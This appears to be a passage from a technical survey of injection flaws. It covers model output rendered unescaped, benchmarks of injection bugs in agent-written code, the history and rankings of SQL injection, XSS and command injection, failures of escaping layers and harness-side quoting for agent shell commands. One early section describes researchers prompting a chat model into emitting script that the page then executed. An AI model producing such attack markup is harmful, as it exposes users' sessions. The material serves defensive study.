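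The boundary between text and markup is less visible in Markdown, which allows HTML tags in the middle of ordinary text. A program that converts Markdown for a web page may pass those tags through. If it does, a reply about Java that mentions `List<String>` without code marks will appear as "List", because the browser takes the rest for an unknown tag. A reply that tells the user to put a page's name inside a `<title>` tag may lose more text, since the browser can treat the remainder of the reply as a title and not display it. Backticks would prevent both problems because Markdown treats text between them as literal, although the same habit ruins commit messages in a shell.

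### Model output rendered without escaping

In the cases researchers have documented, someone deliberately provoked the harmful output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw in the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The page inserted the model's replies as HTML without encoding them. When a prompt led the model to produce markup containing a script, the browser ran the script with access to the user's session. This is cross-site scripting, a familiar form of injection on the web. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that an application might also save such a reply, for example as a support ticket, and another person's browser would later run the script.

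Another application they discuss used the template engine Jinja2, a program that fills blanks in a text with values and evaluates expressions between double curly brackets. The application should have put the model's reply into a blank, but it used the reply as the template, so the engine ran any expressions the reply contained.

Either mistake can have an effect without an attacker. If a user asked the second application how to write a form letter, the model might well answer with an example such as `Dear {{ name }}`. If the engine had no value for `name`, it would remove the expression by default, and the user would see "Dear" followed by a space.

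Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model in such attacks usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the vulnerability. That fits both of these applications, which would have had the same problem with text typed by a person. It cannot be true of software written by a model, which their study leaves out.

OWASP treats all these cases as one risk, which arises when an application passes model output to another component without enough checking or encoding. Its examples include shells, browsers, databases, file paths and email templates. OWASP reasons that because a prompt can control what a model writes, the application in effect gives its users indirect access to those components. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output for the place where it will appear.

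Escaping works well when the model's output is data, but less well when a component must act on the structure the model writes. Few applications would let an ordinary user write SQL, and escaping an entire query would turn it into text that does nothing. Chat pages are an intermediate case, because readers want headings and lists but no scripts. Encoding everything would show them raw tags, so developers tend to use an HTML sanitizer, which keeps permitted markup and removes the rest.

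### Injection flaws in model-written programs

Researchers can test the security of a program written by a model by attacking it. *BaxBench* does this on 392 tasks for the server side of web applications, using attacks that security experts wrote by hand. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generates the tasks, tests and attacks automatically. It avoids publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, since a model may have seen those in training. *A.S.E* (2025) works with existing projects and illustrates the possible outcomes with one SQL task. One model's answer passed the user's input as a parameter, while another worked but pasted the input into the query. A third did not fit into the project, and this was the only failure that ordinary testing would have caught.

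Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code and asked agents to rewrite it. Each case became three tasks, one each for rewriting a function, a file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

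Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Their code both worked and withstood the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate. The table shows the results for injection flaws, pooled over the six agents.

| Flaw in the original code | Cases | Code works (%) | Code works and withstands the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
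| SQL injection | 8 | 81.9 | 19.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 6 | 90.7 | 31.5 |
| Operating-system command injection | 12 | 91.7 | 34.7 |
| Other command injection | 5 | 71.1 | 30.0 |
| Code injection | 9 | 88.9 | 4.9 |

The eight SQL cases gave 144 attempts. Of these, 118 produced working code, and 90 of the 118 were still open to SQL injection.

The benchmark shows that an agent can be good at making software work and still leave an injection flaw in it, even when a standard remedy exists. The percentages do not mean that four out of five queries in model-written software are unsafe, because Wu and colleagues started from places where someone had already made a mistake. For the public vulnerabilities, they also favoured large projects and fixes that touched many lines. Eight cases are also very few.

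In one case, a program must run `mount`, the command that attaches a disk, with values from a database. Four of the six agents passed the values as a list of separate arguments, without a shell. The other two pasted them into a string for `sh -c`, so their template is much like QuoteBench's wrapper. Both designs passed all the functional tests. Claude Fable 5, one of the four that used a list, added a comment saying that the list prevented injection.

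Some failures seem to come from memorized code. When security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent, they found that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code along with its flaw. Prior exposure to the public benchmark probably lowered scores in some cases, although it would normally be expected to raise them. The surrounding code may have a similar effect. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 20.0% of the tasks that asked for a function and in 30.7% of those that asked for a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to restore the old design when it is filling a gap in existing code.

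Wu and colleagues repeated the trial with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others gained 15.6 and 16.9 percentage points, with almost no change in how often the code worked. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only 1.1 points. So the three stronger agents knew more about security than they had used, much as models in QuoteBench could quote for a wrapper once the prompt mentioned it. But the agents still failed more than half of the tasks, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that the models also lack some security knowledge.

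The agents often failed on different tasks. At least one of the six succeeded in 44.0% of the tasks, well above the best single agent's rate, so a second model might catch some of what the first one misses.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides better evidence about software in actual use. In vibe coding, a person describes an application and an AI agent writes nearly all of it. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which the agents Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly sampled 200 of the web applications that were publicly online. AI auditors searched the source code, another agent tested whether the suspected flaws were real, and two of the researchers reviewed each one that remained. This process reduced 11,150 raw reports, many of them duplicates, to 1,186 vulnerabilities.

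Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability. Injection accounted for 199 of the 1,186 flaws and affected 54% of the applications, second only to faulty access control. There were 102 injection flaws in code that runs on the server, 95 in code that runs in the browser, and two in configuration files.

Some flaws arose because an agent added a protection in one place and left older code without it. Deng and colleagues attribute 110 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to this pattern, and injection was one of the categories where it was common. An agent that used a parameter in one query may still have pasted a value into another, so a reviewer has to check every place where the program builds a query or a page.

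OWASP reports injection in only 3.08% of applications, but Deng and colleagues caution against comparing that figure directly with their own results, because OWASP covered different software and used different methods. Deng and colleagues did not audit a matching sample of applications written by people, so their study shows that injection is common in the kind of software they audited, but not whether human programmers would have done better.

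## What the record of injection flaws shows

Deng and colleagues had no matching set of human-written applications for comparison. However, human programmers have been trying to get rid of injection flaws for more than 25 years, and public databases count the flaws that remain. These counts help in judging which repairs worked, but they don't give a human error rate to compare with a model's.

### First reports

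Poll traces the basic mistake to the 1950s, when "phone phreaks" operated telephone exchanges by playing tones into the line. This worked because the exchanges took their control signals from the same channel that carried voices. Poll does not count this as a forwarding flaw, since the caller reached the exchange directly, with no program in between.

*How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013) credits Jeff Forristal with the first public discussion of SQL injection, written in December 1998 under the name Rain Forrest Puppy. Forristal was writing about ways to break into Windows servers and noticed that an outsider could change what a website's query did.

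Research on cross-site scripting began a year later, in mid-December 1999. Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) says that a small group of the company's security engineers considered six names for it on 16 January 2000, including "Fraudulent Scripting", and agreed on the present name the next day. On 2 February, the CERT Coordination Center published a warning, *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000), about sites that "inadvertently include malicious HTML tags or script" in pages they build from unvalidated input. That description correctly places the fault in the program that writes the page, but the word "unvalidated" suggests that the fix is to check the input.

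### Current rankings

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of types of software weakness called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. It bases the list on CVE records, the numbered public entries for individual vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes the newest edition, which covers 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025. Each type of weakness gets a score:

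score = frequency × average severity × 100

MITRE scales both frequency and severity from 0 to 1, so a very common flaw with modest effects can outrank a rare, disastrous one.

The ranks in the table come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and the record counts come from Helme's *XSS ranked 1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA* (2026). The last column gives the number of records that also appear in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws attackers have used, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains.

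| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | Records | Known exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 1 | 7,303 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3 | 3,758 | 4 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 7 | 748 | 20 |
| Command injection, general | 23 | 13 | 550 | 2 |

Helme sells a service that monitors websites for cross-site scripting. The counts are approximate: across all 25 types they add up to about 4% less than MITRE's total, and some of the lower counts are hard to reconcile with MITRE's ranking. Errors of that size hardly affect the main result that cross-site scripting accounts for nearly a fifth of the year's records.

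The last column, however, shows that attackers are known to have used about one in 37 of the operating-system command injection flaws, but only about one in a thousand of the other two leading types. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) covers the 182 exploited records separately. It ranks operating-system command injection first and cross-site scripting tenth, while SQL injection is not in the top ten. MITRE's possible explanations are that code scanners find some flaws more easily than others, some flaws give attackers more of what they want, and some attacks are easier to detect. Command injection is probably more useful to an attacker than most cross-site scripting because it lets the attacker run programs on the server. It also involves the shell, which coding agents constantly write commands for.

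OWASP ranks risks by a different method. For *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), companies contributed test results for over 2.8 million applications, and OWASP counted how many had at least one flaw of each type. An application with 4,000 injection flaws therefore counts the same as one with four. Injection came fifth, down from third in 2021, although no other category has more CVE records. Injection has more than 62,000, according to a blog summary of OWASP's data by rprescottstearns (2026). Broken access control, which OWASP ranks first, has 32,654.

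*Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken, follows the list from its early editions. Injection ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017 and has fallen since, even though the category grew to include cross-site scripting, which had its own entry until 2017. Muhammad and colleagues conclude that the share of applications affected by injection is declining, but the number of CVE records for it is not.

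### Why the counts are hard to read

Cross-site scripting records rose by more than 3,000 in a year and SQL injection records by almost 1,000, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). These increases don't necessarily mean that programmers got worse, because the total number of CVE records also grew, and publishers assigned a weakness type to 67% of them, up from 53% the year before. MITRE also stopped merging specific types into broader ones, which lowered the counts of several broad types and may be part of the reason general command injection fell ten places in the ranking.

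The totals also depend on who is looking for flaws, so they can change even when the software doesn't. The Stack, a technology news site, reported 48,185 new CVE records for 2025, of which over 8,000 were for cross-site scripting. Patchstack, a firm that specialises in plugins for the website software WordPress, assigned 7,007 of the year's records. The security researcher Patrick Garrity told The Stack that most of the cross-site scripting records came from WordPress plugins and from older vulnerabilities.

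OWASP's ranking avoids some of these problems, because repeated flaws in one application do not raise a category's figure. But a category can fall in rank simply because others rise, as misconfiguration did in 2025, and OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly cover what automated tests can find. Neither ranking records how the faulty software built its queries or pages. A vulnerable program may have had no protection, or it may have used parameters everywhere except in one forgotten query. Comparing the repairs therefore requires looking at how each one works.

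### From filters to types

The oldest repair is a filter that rejects any input value that looks dangerous. It leaves the template and the parser unchanged and only reduces what can reach the blank. In Alata and Gimenez's notation, if *A* is the set of values the filter accepts, the program is safe when every string in both *A* and *F* also belongs to *E*. This is easy to ensure for a card type, where the filter can accept only digits. It is much harder for a surname such as O'Neill, because the apostrophe is also the character that ends a value in SQL, and the filter must either accept it or reject a real name.

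PHP, a programming language for websites, had a setting called `magic_quotes` that escaped incoming data so that programmers would not have to. It automatically put a backslash before apostrophes and a few other characters in every value, regardless of where the program would use it. `O\'Neill` is correct inside a quoted value in MySQL, but the backslash is visible if the program prints the name on a web page. The setting also did not protect against input such as `2 OR 1=1`, which can change a query without quotation marks.

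Poll uses PHP's `magic_quotes` setting as the classic example of escaping at the wrong point. PHP's developers deprecated the setting in version 5.3.0 and removed it in 5.4.0, in 2012. Escaping at output makes more sense because the destination is known by then, but the programmer has to choose the right function every time.

Parameterised queries keep the value out of the query string, so *F* no longer matters. Poll describes this as reducing the expressive power of the interface, since the value can no longer add anything to the query except itself. SQLCHECK, by comparison, lets the program build any string and then looks for bad ones while the program runs.

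Parameters only help if programmers use them. Poll notes that even people who know the benefits may paste strings together because it is convenient. The designers of Wyvern, an experimental programming language, tried to make the safe approach just as convenient. A Wyvern programmer can write SQL or HTML directly in the program, and the language treats it as structured data throughout.

An argument list does for commands roughly what parameters do for queries. A Python program can sort the guest list like this:

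`subprocess.run(["sort", "guest list.txt"])`

Python starts `sort` with one argument and without a shell, so the name isn't split at the space. The programmer also can't use shell features such as `>`, which sends output to a file, and has to arrange that separately. Avoiding the shell only prevents errors in how the shell interprets the name. `sort` could still treat a file name with a leading dash as an option, as `cat` did with `-n`, and the catalogue of weaknesses lists this separately as argument injection. The list is also less reliable on Windows, where programs receive their arguments as one string and split it themselves.

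The most recent approach uses types, the labels by which a programming language distinguishes kinds of data. Poll distinguishes two uses. A type can record which language a text belongs to, so that HTML and plain text are not interchangeable, or whether the text comes from a trusted source. Research on the second use goes back to the 1970s, well before SQL injection. The two work together when only a few approved functions, called constructors, can produce a value of the type "safe HTML". A programmer who passes ordinary text to a function that expects safe HTML then gets an error before the program runs.

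Google developed this approach for web pages. In Closure Templates, its system for filling in page templates, the compiler works out where each variable will appear and inserts the escaping for that position. This is automatic, as `magic_quotes` was, but the escaping happens on output, when the destination is known. Trusted Types extends the idea to scripts that change a page already open in the browser. Such a script can normally replace part of the page with any string, which the browser then parses as HTML. With Trusted Types switched on, the browser rejects plain strings there and accepts only values produced by an approved function.

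Under this scheme, a reviewer has to check only the approved functions, whereas previously any line that wrote to the page could contain the flaw. The code still uses strings, and an approved function can contain a mistake.

A simple calculation shows how these repairs differ. Suppose that a program builds queries or pages in *N* places, that a share *s* of them paste strings together, and that each pasted string is unsafe with probability *q*. The expected number of flaws is

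*N* × *s* × *q*

With illustrative figures of 1,000 places, one in ten of them pasted, and a 5% chance of error in each pasted place, the formula gives five flaws. Training and better escaping functions reduce *q*. Parameters and argument lists reduce *s* if programmers choose them. Types make the safe choice compulsory, so *s* falls almost to zero. The number of recorded flaws can keep rising even while habits improve, because *N* grows with the amount of software in the world.

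### Did removing the string work better?

Google is the most promising case. Poll (2018) describes the automatic escaping in Google's templates as a success and the work on Trusted Types as still in progress. But Google has the unusual ability to enforce a rule across a huge shared codebase and pay people to convert the old code. A small company that adopted the same types only for new code would probably benefit less.

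Cross-site scripting is still routine elsewhere. Microsoft dealt with more than 970 cases between January 2024 and mid-2025, or over 50 a month (Microsoft, 2025). They ranged from cases that could affect only the person who typed the text to critical ones that needed no click from the victim. Microsoft has a large security staff, so ignorance of the flaw is probably not the cause. But the figure covers many products of different ages and does not separate those with safe types from those without, so comparing it with Google's experience would not be a fair test of safe types.

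In its comments on the 2025 list, MITRE names injection as one of the entire classes of defect that developers could eliminate through better planning and design. This is an aim, not a measurement of how much any repair reduces the number of flaws.

Comparing SQL injection with cross-site scripting seems to offer a rough test of whether keeping values out of the string works better than escaping them. The standard repair for SQL injection takes the value out of the query string. A web page has to reach the browser as a string, and most protection against cross-site scripting has consisted of escaping. Cross-site scripting has about twice as many records as SQL injection, which fits the idea that keeping values out of the string works better. There are other explanations, however. Web pages mix several languages and have far more places for a value than a typical set of queries, and the search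 for flaws in WordPress plugins inflates the count.

Command injection fits this pattern less well. Programmers could start a program with a list of arguments long before the web existed, yet attackers still exploit this type of flaw more than any other. Many programmers evidently went on building shell strings. A function that avoids the shell string protects only the code that calls it, and programmers won't necessarily use it just because it is available.

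Muhammad and colleagues are similarly careful about the decline in OWASP's figures. They suggest better platforms and programming interfaces as the cause, but add a question mark.

Memory corruption is a useful parallel. In lecture notes from 2024, Poll cites Microsoft's finding that memory corruption still made up about 70% of the security flaws the company fixed in 2019, after two decades of effort and large investments. Careful programming in unsafe languages had not eliminated these errors, but safe languages rule out most of them. Safe languages do not prevent injection, however, because a Python program can paste together a bad query as easily as a C program can.

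A parameter cannot change the parse tree of a query, however careless the programmer. This follows from how the database works, so no statistics are needed to show it. Filtering and escaping have no such guarantee, and PHP's attempt to automate escaping on input failed badly enough that its developers withdrew it. It is not known how much each repair reduced the number of flaws across all software. But SQL injection persists more than a quarter of a century after Forristal described it, which shows that an optional repair is not enough to end the problem.

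### Programmers and agents

An agent resembles the programmer who pastes strings, but its *N* grows with use, because a coding agent writes a new command for nearly every step. A programmer's *N* grows only when somebody adds code, since the program may run the same query a million times.

Agents' commands and programmers' queries differ even more in how they are reviewed. Colleagues can read a programmer's query, a scanner can check it, and a user who finds a flaw can report it. An agent's command usually runs within seconds of being written, often without anyone reading it.

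The public databases will contain almost no trace of self-injection, because CVE records describe flaws in products that other people use, not individual errors such as a garbled commit message. Agents could go on damaging their own commands every day even if the number of records fell to zero. Finding these errors would require logs that keep both the intended text and what the interpreter received.

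Agents are also less consistent than experienced programmers. A programmer who has learned to use parameters will mostly go on using them, and a team can require them. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested did not all choose an argument list for the `mount` code. Even a single model can quote the same text differently from one run to the next, because developers normally run models with some randomness. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence about the next command than it would be for a fixed template.

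The biggest difference may be how quickly a repair can spread. Millions of programmers had to change their habits and their old programs to use parameterised queries, and some still have not. An agent acts only through the tools that its harness provides. If the developer of a popular harness replaced a tool that takes a command string with one that takes an argument list, every agent running on it would change on the day of the update and could not go back to pasting strings for convenience. But an agent that needs pipes, loops or a remote shell will still need a tool that accepts a string, and for those commands it will depend on correct quoting, as programmers did in 1998.

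## Escaping layers and why they fail

A program can handle quoting for whoever writes the command by using an escaping layer, code that takes a finished value and rewrites the characters an interpreter would act on. The layer applies fixed rules and doesn't need to understand the text, so it should be more reliable than a language model that works out the quoting each time. Even so, developers have had to repair escaping layers in PostgreSQL, Git and the standard libraries of several programming languages since 2024.

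### What an escaping function has to know

Let *e* be a function that escapes values for one position in a command or document, and *d* the rule by which the receiving parser turns the escaped text back into a value. The function is correct if two things hold for every value *v*:

- *e*(*v*) stays within its position, so nothing in it ends the value early or starts a new piece of syntax.
- *d*(*e*(*v*)) = *v*.

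The equation is the round-trip condition for a single value. It implies that two different values can never have the same escaped form, which is why the escape character needs escaping too. If a function wrote a line break as `\n` but didn't escape backslashes, the Windows path `C:\notes` would be decoded as `C:`, a line break and `otes`.

Each position has its own special characters, which is why O'Neill & Co needed four different forms in one web page. Hermerschmidt and colleagues point out that an encoder used in the wrong position may still escape some of that position's special characters by coincidence. A test with one awkward name can therefore pass even though the encoder is wrong for that position.

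When one language sits inside another, the order of escaping matters. The receiver decodes from the outside in, so the writer must escape for the innermost language first and work outwards. The company's search link needs the web-address codes first and the HTML codes second, which gives `O%27Neill%20%26%20Co`. The opposite order gives `O%26%2339%3BNeill%20%26amp%3B%20Co`. The browser finds no HTML codes there and sends the text on unchanged. The server then decodes the percent codes and searches for a company called `O&#39;Neill &amp; Co`.

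The writer also needs to know how many layers there are. In JSON, and inside double quotes in a shell, a literal backslash is written as two. Each such layer doubles the count, so one backslash becomes 2ⁿ after *n* layers, or eight after three. Escaping for one layer too many produces two backslashes instead of one. Escaping for one too few leaves the last parser with a single backslash, which it may treat as escaping the next character.

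### Encoders generated from a grammar

A programmer who fills in templates has to identify each position and choose the right encoder for it. Frameworks designed to do this automatically are often incomplete. Hermerschmidt and colleagues cite a study by Weinberger and colleagues of 14 web frameworks, only one of which covered HTML, JavaScript, style sheets and web addresses.

Their own 2015 proposal moves the work to the person who defines the language, who writes a context-free grammar and adds an encoding table to each token that can hold data. The table lists the control tokens and an escape sequence for each. A generator built on MontiCore, a toolkit for designing languages, then produces a parser, an unparser, and matching encoders and decoders.

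One of their examples is a small language for lists of tags, such as `<travel>,<food>`. The text inside a tag has this encoding table:

| Character in the text | What the unparser writes |
|---|---|
| `\` | `\\` |
| `,` | `\,` |
| `<` | `\<` |
| `>` | `\>` |

A developer who wants the tag "salt, pepper" puts those words unchanged into the text field of the tree. The unparser writes `<salt\, pepper>`, and on the receiving end the decoder removes the backslash after the parser has found the end of the tag. The developer never calls an escaping function, so they cannot pick the wrong one. They can still use templates, but the generated parser first turns the template into a tree, and the values go into the tree's data fields.

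The method is meant to guarantee the round trip even when an attacker chose the data, but this depends on the encoding table. If the table omits a control token, or if an escape sequence produces another control token, the generated unparser has an injection flaw. For example, if the table for tags had no row for the backslash, the tag `notes\` would become `<notes\>`, and the reader would take `\>` as part of the text and miss the end of the tag. To catch such errors, the unparser checks every encoded value against the definition of its token. In the tag language, a backslash may appear only before one of the four special characters, so the unparser would reject `notes\`, but a looser definition would let it through.

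Hermerschmidt et al. thank a colleague for finding a cross-site scripting flaw in an early version of their own table of escaping rules for HTML. These rules are easy to get wrong because they change within a page. For example, the comparison `5 &lt; 6` works in the code attached to a button but not in a script block.

The finished encoders were tested on a web page that repeated the user's input in several positions. An automated scanner sent 100 attack strings and raised two alerts, both false. Eleven more strings, tried by hand, all appeared in the browser as ordinary text. The trial was small, but it tested the encoders against the browser's parser, which the generator had not produced.

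The method assumes what the paper calls "an idealized world", where the unparser and the parser come from the same grammar. Bash and the major browsers were not built that way, so an unparser for one of them has to be based on someone's description of a program that other people wrote and can change.

*Eliminating Input-Based Attacks by Deriving Automated Encoders and Decoders from Context-Free Grammars* (Bieschke, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) presents McHammerCoder, a tool that derives the encoding from the grammar, so nobody has to write an encoding table. The tool also handles binary formats.

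In 2020, Hermerschmidt and colleagues presented a tool that looks for injection flaws in existing programs, even if the output language has no written grammar. The tool traces which parts of a program's output come from its input. The rest must be keywords that the program added, so the tool tries inputs containing those keywords. If the structure changes when the output is parsed again, the tool has found an injection. The slides for their talk include promising case studies with flaws they had planted, but no quantitative evaluation. The tool also gets little information from programs that fill in templates, because their output varies too little. In the slides, Hermerschmidt and colleagues recommend generated unparsers over detection, which can never be complete.

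### Four layers that failed

PostgreSQL's client library, libpq, includes functions for escaping values. In February 2025, the project disclosed that text passed through any of four of these functions could still break out of its quotation marks. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), injection required the application to pass the result to psql, the database's command-line program.

The cause was character encoding, the rule that assigns bytes to characters. Many encodings use two or more bytes for some characters. If a character is invalid or incomplete, two programs can place its end at different points, so one may read a nearby byte as an apostrophe while the other reads it as part of the broken character. The database server checks the encoding, so escaped text sent straight to it posed no danger, but PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2025) explain that psql and similar client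 programs had never checked it carefully.

The repaired functions report an error when they can. Functions with no way to report one now replace the invalid bytes with others that cannot end the quotation and that make the server reject the query, as Freund explains in *Fix handling of invalidly encoded data in escaping functions*. The repair works only if the function, the server and everything between them use the same encoding. A week later, PostgreSQL corrected "one serious oversight" in the repair. Two of the functions ignored the length the caller specified, so they could add unwanted text to the output.

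The same February release fixed an encoding error that could occur without an attacker. In Shift JIS, an older encoding for Japanese, the second byte of some characters, such as 表, is identical to a backslash. psql damaged these characters when it cleaned up file paths, so users could not open files with such names. An agent that queries PostgreSQL from a shell is likely to use psql.

On Windows, the difficulty was knowing which program would read the text. When a program written in Rust starts another program, it supplies a list of arguments. According to Rust's documentation, these are guaranteed to arrive unchanged, without a shell evaluating them. But Windows programs receive their arguments as one string, so Rust has to join them first. Most programs split the string in much the same way, but batch files, which are scripts for cmd.exe, are an exception because cmd.exe has its own rules.

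*CVE-2024-24576* (Albini, 2024) reports that Rust's special escaping for batch files was not thorough enough, so an attacker could use a crafted argument to run commands. The Rust team found no escaping that was correct for cmd.exe in all cases. Since version 1.77.2, Rust therefore returns an error if it cannot escape an argument safely, so it may reject some harmless arguments.

That repair was also incomplete. Rust looked at the end of a file's name to decide whether to apply the cmd.exe escaping rules, but its check did not ignore certain trailing characters that Windows ignores, so Rust could fail to apply the rules. This time the flaw was in the check rather than the rules themselves. Rust corrected it in September 2024, with the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024).

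RyotaK, who reported the flaw, found the same weakness in several programming languages, according to CERT/CC. CERT/CC noted that Microsoft had described the problems with quoting arguments on Windows as early as 2011. The argument list therefore depends on a hidden escaping layer on Windows, whereas on Linux it keeps a value out of any string that a shell parses.

In Git's case, the same program wrote and read the text, which was a file of Git's settings. When Git reads a value, it removes any carriage return at the end, presumably because Windows text files have one at the end of every line. When it wrote a value, it did not protect a final carriage return with quotation marks, so the character was lost when Git read the value back.

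GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* explains that if the folder name of a submodule (a project stored inside another project) ended in a carriage return, Git dropped that character and put the files in the wrong place. OSV's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 because an attacker could use it to run code. Writing a value and reading it back would have exposed the error, but only if the tester had thought to try a carriage return.

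HTML sanitizers have to do more than escape. A sanitizer parses the markup, removes or rewrites the dangerous parts, and turns the result back into text, which the browser then parses again (*Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, Black Hat Europe talk summary, 2024). The research paper of the same title (Klein and Johns, 2024) reports that sanitizers on web servers parse some markup differently from browsers. An attacker can exploit this with markup that the sanitizer misreads.

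The talk's summary calls sanitizing on the server "inherently broken". This may go too far, because the HTML standard specifies how to parse any input, and a careful programmer could follow it exactly. Even so, two perfect parsers would not be enough, because HTML does not fully satisfy the round-trip condition. Under the standard, a parser drops a line break at the start of a `pre` block, which holds preformatted text such as code, and the standard method of writing the block back out as HTML does not restore it. A code sample that begins with blank lines can therefore lose one each time it passes through a sanitizer.

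### How two parsers come to disagree

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, 2023) traces 18 known parser differentials to the design decisions that caused them. Ali and Smith chose cases whose causes they could establish with confidence, so the survey cannot show how common each pattern is.

One kind of failure occurs when two programs convert the same name or address to a standard form by different rules. In an F5 product, two web servers did this, so the server in front approved one address and the server behind it opened another. Rust's check of batch file names had the same fault.

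A difference in how two programs interpret one format can also cause a difference in how they interpret another. In 2022, a researcher found that Zoom's server and the recipient's Zoom program both accepted an invalid character they should have rejected, but interpreted it differently. As a result, they separated chat messages at different points. The flaw in PostgreSQL's functions also began with invalid characters and led to a difference in how SQL was interpreted.

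Parsers can also disagree about valid input. The JSON standard recommends, but does not require, unique names within a record. Given `{"city": "Oslo", "city": "Rome"}`, one parser may keep Oslo and another Rome, and neither breaks the standard. A model that writes a long record as plain text could repeat a name by accident.

Two programs may recover the same parse tree and act on it differently. GitLab, a site for sharing code, had a flaw in which the front server ignored an optional line that changed the type of a request, while the server behind it applied that line. Comparing the two servers' parse trees would not have revealed the flaw.

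Ali and Smith also qualify the result that no algorithm can tell whether two context-free grammars accept the same strings. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same strings and assign each one the same structure, which is the more useful question for differentials. For example, two grammars for subtraction might both accept `9-4-2`, but one groups it from the left, giving 3, and the other from the right, giving 7. If every rule puts brackets around the text it produces, the strings become roughly `[[9-4]-2]` and `[9-[4-2]]`. The brackets make the structure part of the string, and the bracketed grammars belong to a class that an algorithm can compare.

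This is encouraging for languages that have a written grammar on both sides, but many programs have none. Ali and Smith found that parsing code is often scattered through a program and never builds a clear tree. One parser they examined just searched its input for a keyword with `grep`. Programs that inspect an agent's commands before they run can have the same weakness, because they also parse text that another program will parse again.

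### Escaping in the harness

QuoteBench's wrapper is a far easier case than a web page. The wrapper has one blank, the program that fills it knows that Bash will read the result, and the blank should always hold exactly one word. The harness can put the model's whole reply in single quotation marks and treat each apostrophe separately, as the `printf` command did. The reply `echo 'ready'` then becomes

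```
bash -c 'echo '\''ready'\'''
```

The outer shell removes this layer of quoting and passes on `echo 'ready'` exactly as the model wrote it.

Li and colleagues ran all 448 stored replies (56 from each of eight models) through a wrapper with standard shell quoting. Every reply had the same outcome as on the direct path, so the 292 commands that the unescaped wrapper had broken all worked again. At their default settings, none of the eight models had managed a full recovery by adapting its own quoting. Quoting in the harness worked better because it does not depend on understanding the command, and the same quoting rule works for a commit message, a regular expression or a program in another language.

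Saving each reply in a temporary script and running the script gave the same 448 outcomes as the direct path. Li and colleagues also tried this on 126 replies to unpublished tasks. Every outcome again matched the direct path, and 87 commands that had failed only in the wrapper worked. With this method, the harness doesn't need to escape the reply, because Bash reads it from a file and no wrapper parses it first.

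Li and colleagues consider both repairs obvious and regard the measurement as their contribution. They add that each repair requires the caller to control the boundary. Escaping has to happen where one program pastes the reply into another command, because the grammar that applies is certain only at that point. If a remote machine or an automated build service adds a shell later, the harness may have no information about it. Escaping as a precaution doesn't help, because on a route with no extra shell the added characters become part of the command, as happened on QuoteBench's direct path.

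The model and the harness can also both compensate for the same boundary. Suppose a developer adds correct escaping to the wrapper but leaves the sentence about the wrapper in the prompt. The wrapper now behaves like a direct path, but the model still writes for the old one. Going by QuoteBench's figures, GPT-5.6-sol would drop from 51 successful tasks to 31, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which ignored the sentence, would rise from 8 to 45. A developer who tested only with the stronger model might conclude that the escaping was faulty and remove it.

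Using a temporary script requires somewhat less knowledge of the route. Li and colleagues suggest temporary scripts for remote and build commands, even though the caller does not control the boundary there. This makes sense because a command such as `bash /tmp/step.sh` contains nothing that an ordinary shell would change, so it passes through several wrappers intact. The script still has to reach the right machine unaltered. A file-copying program can deliver it, but sending it as a heredoc inside an `ssh` command would bring back the escaping problem. Someone also has to delete the file afterwards.

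### Errors inside the model's own string

On the direct path, 33 commands from the 448 public replies and 15 from the 126 unpublished ones had already failed. Neither repair fixed any of them, because a correct escaping layer delivers the model's string unchanged, including any mistakes in it.

To correct such a mistake, the harness would have to know which characters the model meant as data. Consider this command:

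```
git commit -m "Add log for `date`"
```

An agent that writes `date` in backticks in a commit message may want the shell to insert today's date, or it may have added a log for the program `date` and used backticks out of habit. The command string is identical in both cases, so any function that takes only the string must treat them alike and will be wrong in one of them. A harness could assume that backticks in commit messages are always data. That would probably be right more often than not, but it would break commands in which an agent deliberately uses a substitution, for instance to insert the contents of a file.

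Hermerschmidt and colleagues' generated encoders would not help with this command either, because they need a tree in which the message already has its own data field. Once the model has pasted the message into a command, a parser can recover only the tree that Bash would build, in which `date` is a command to run.

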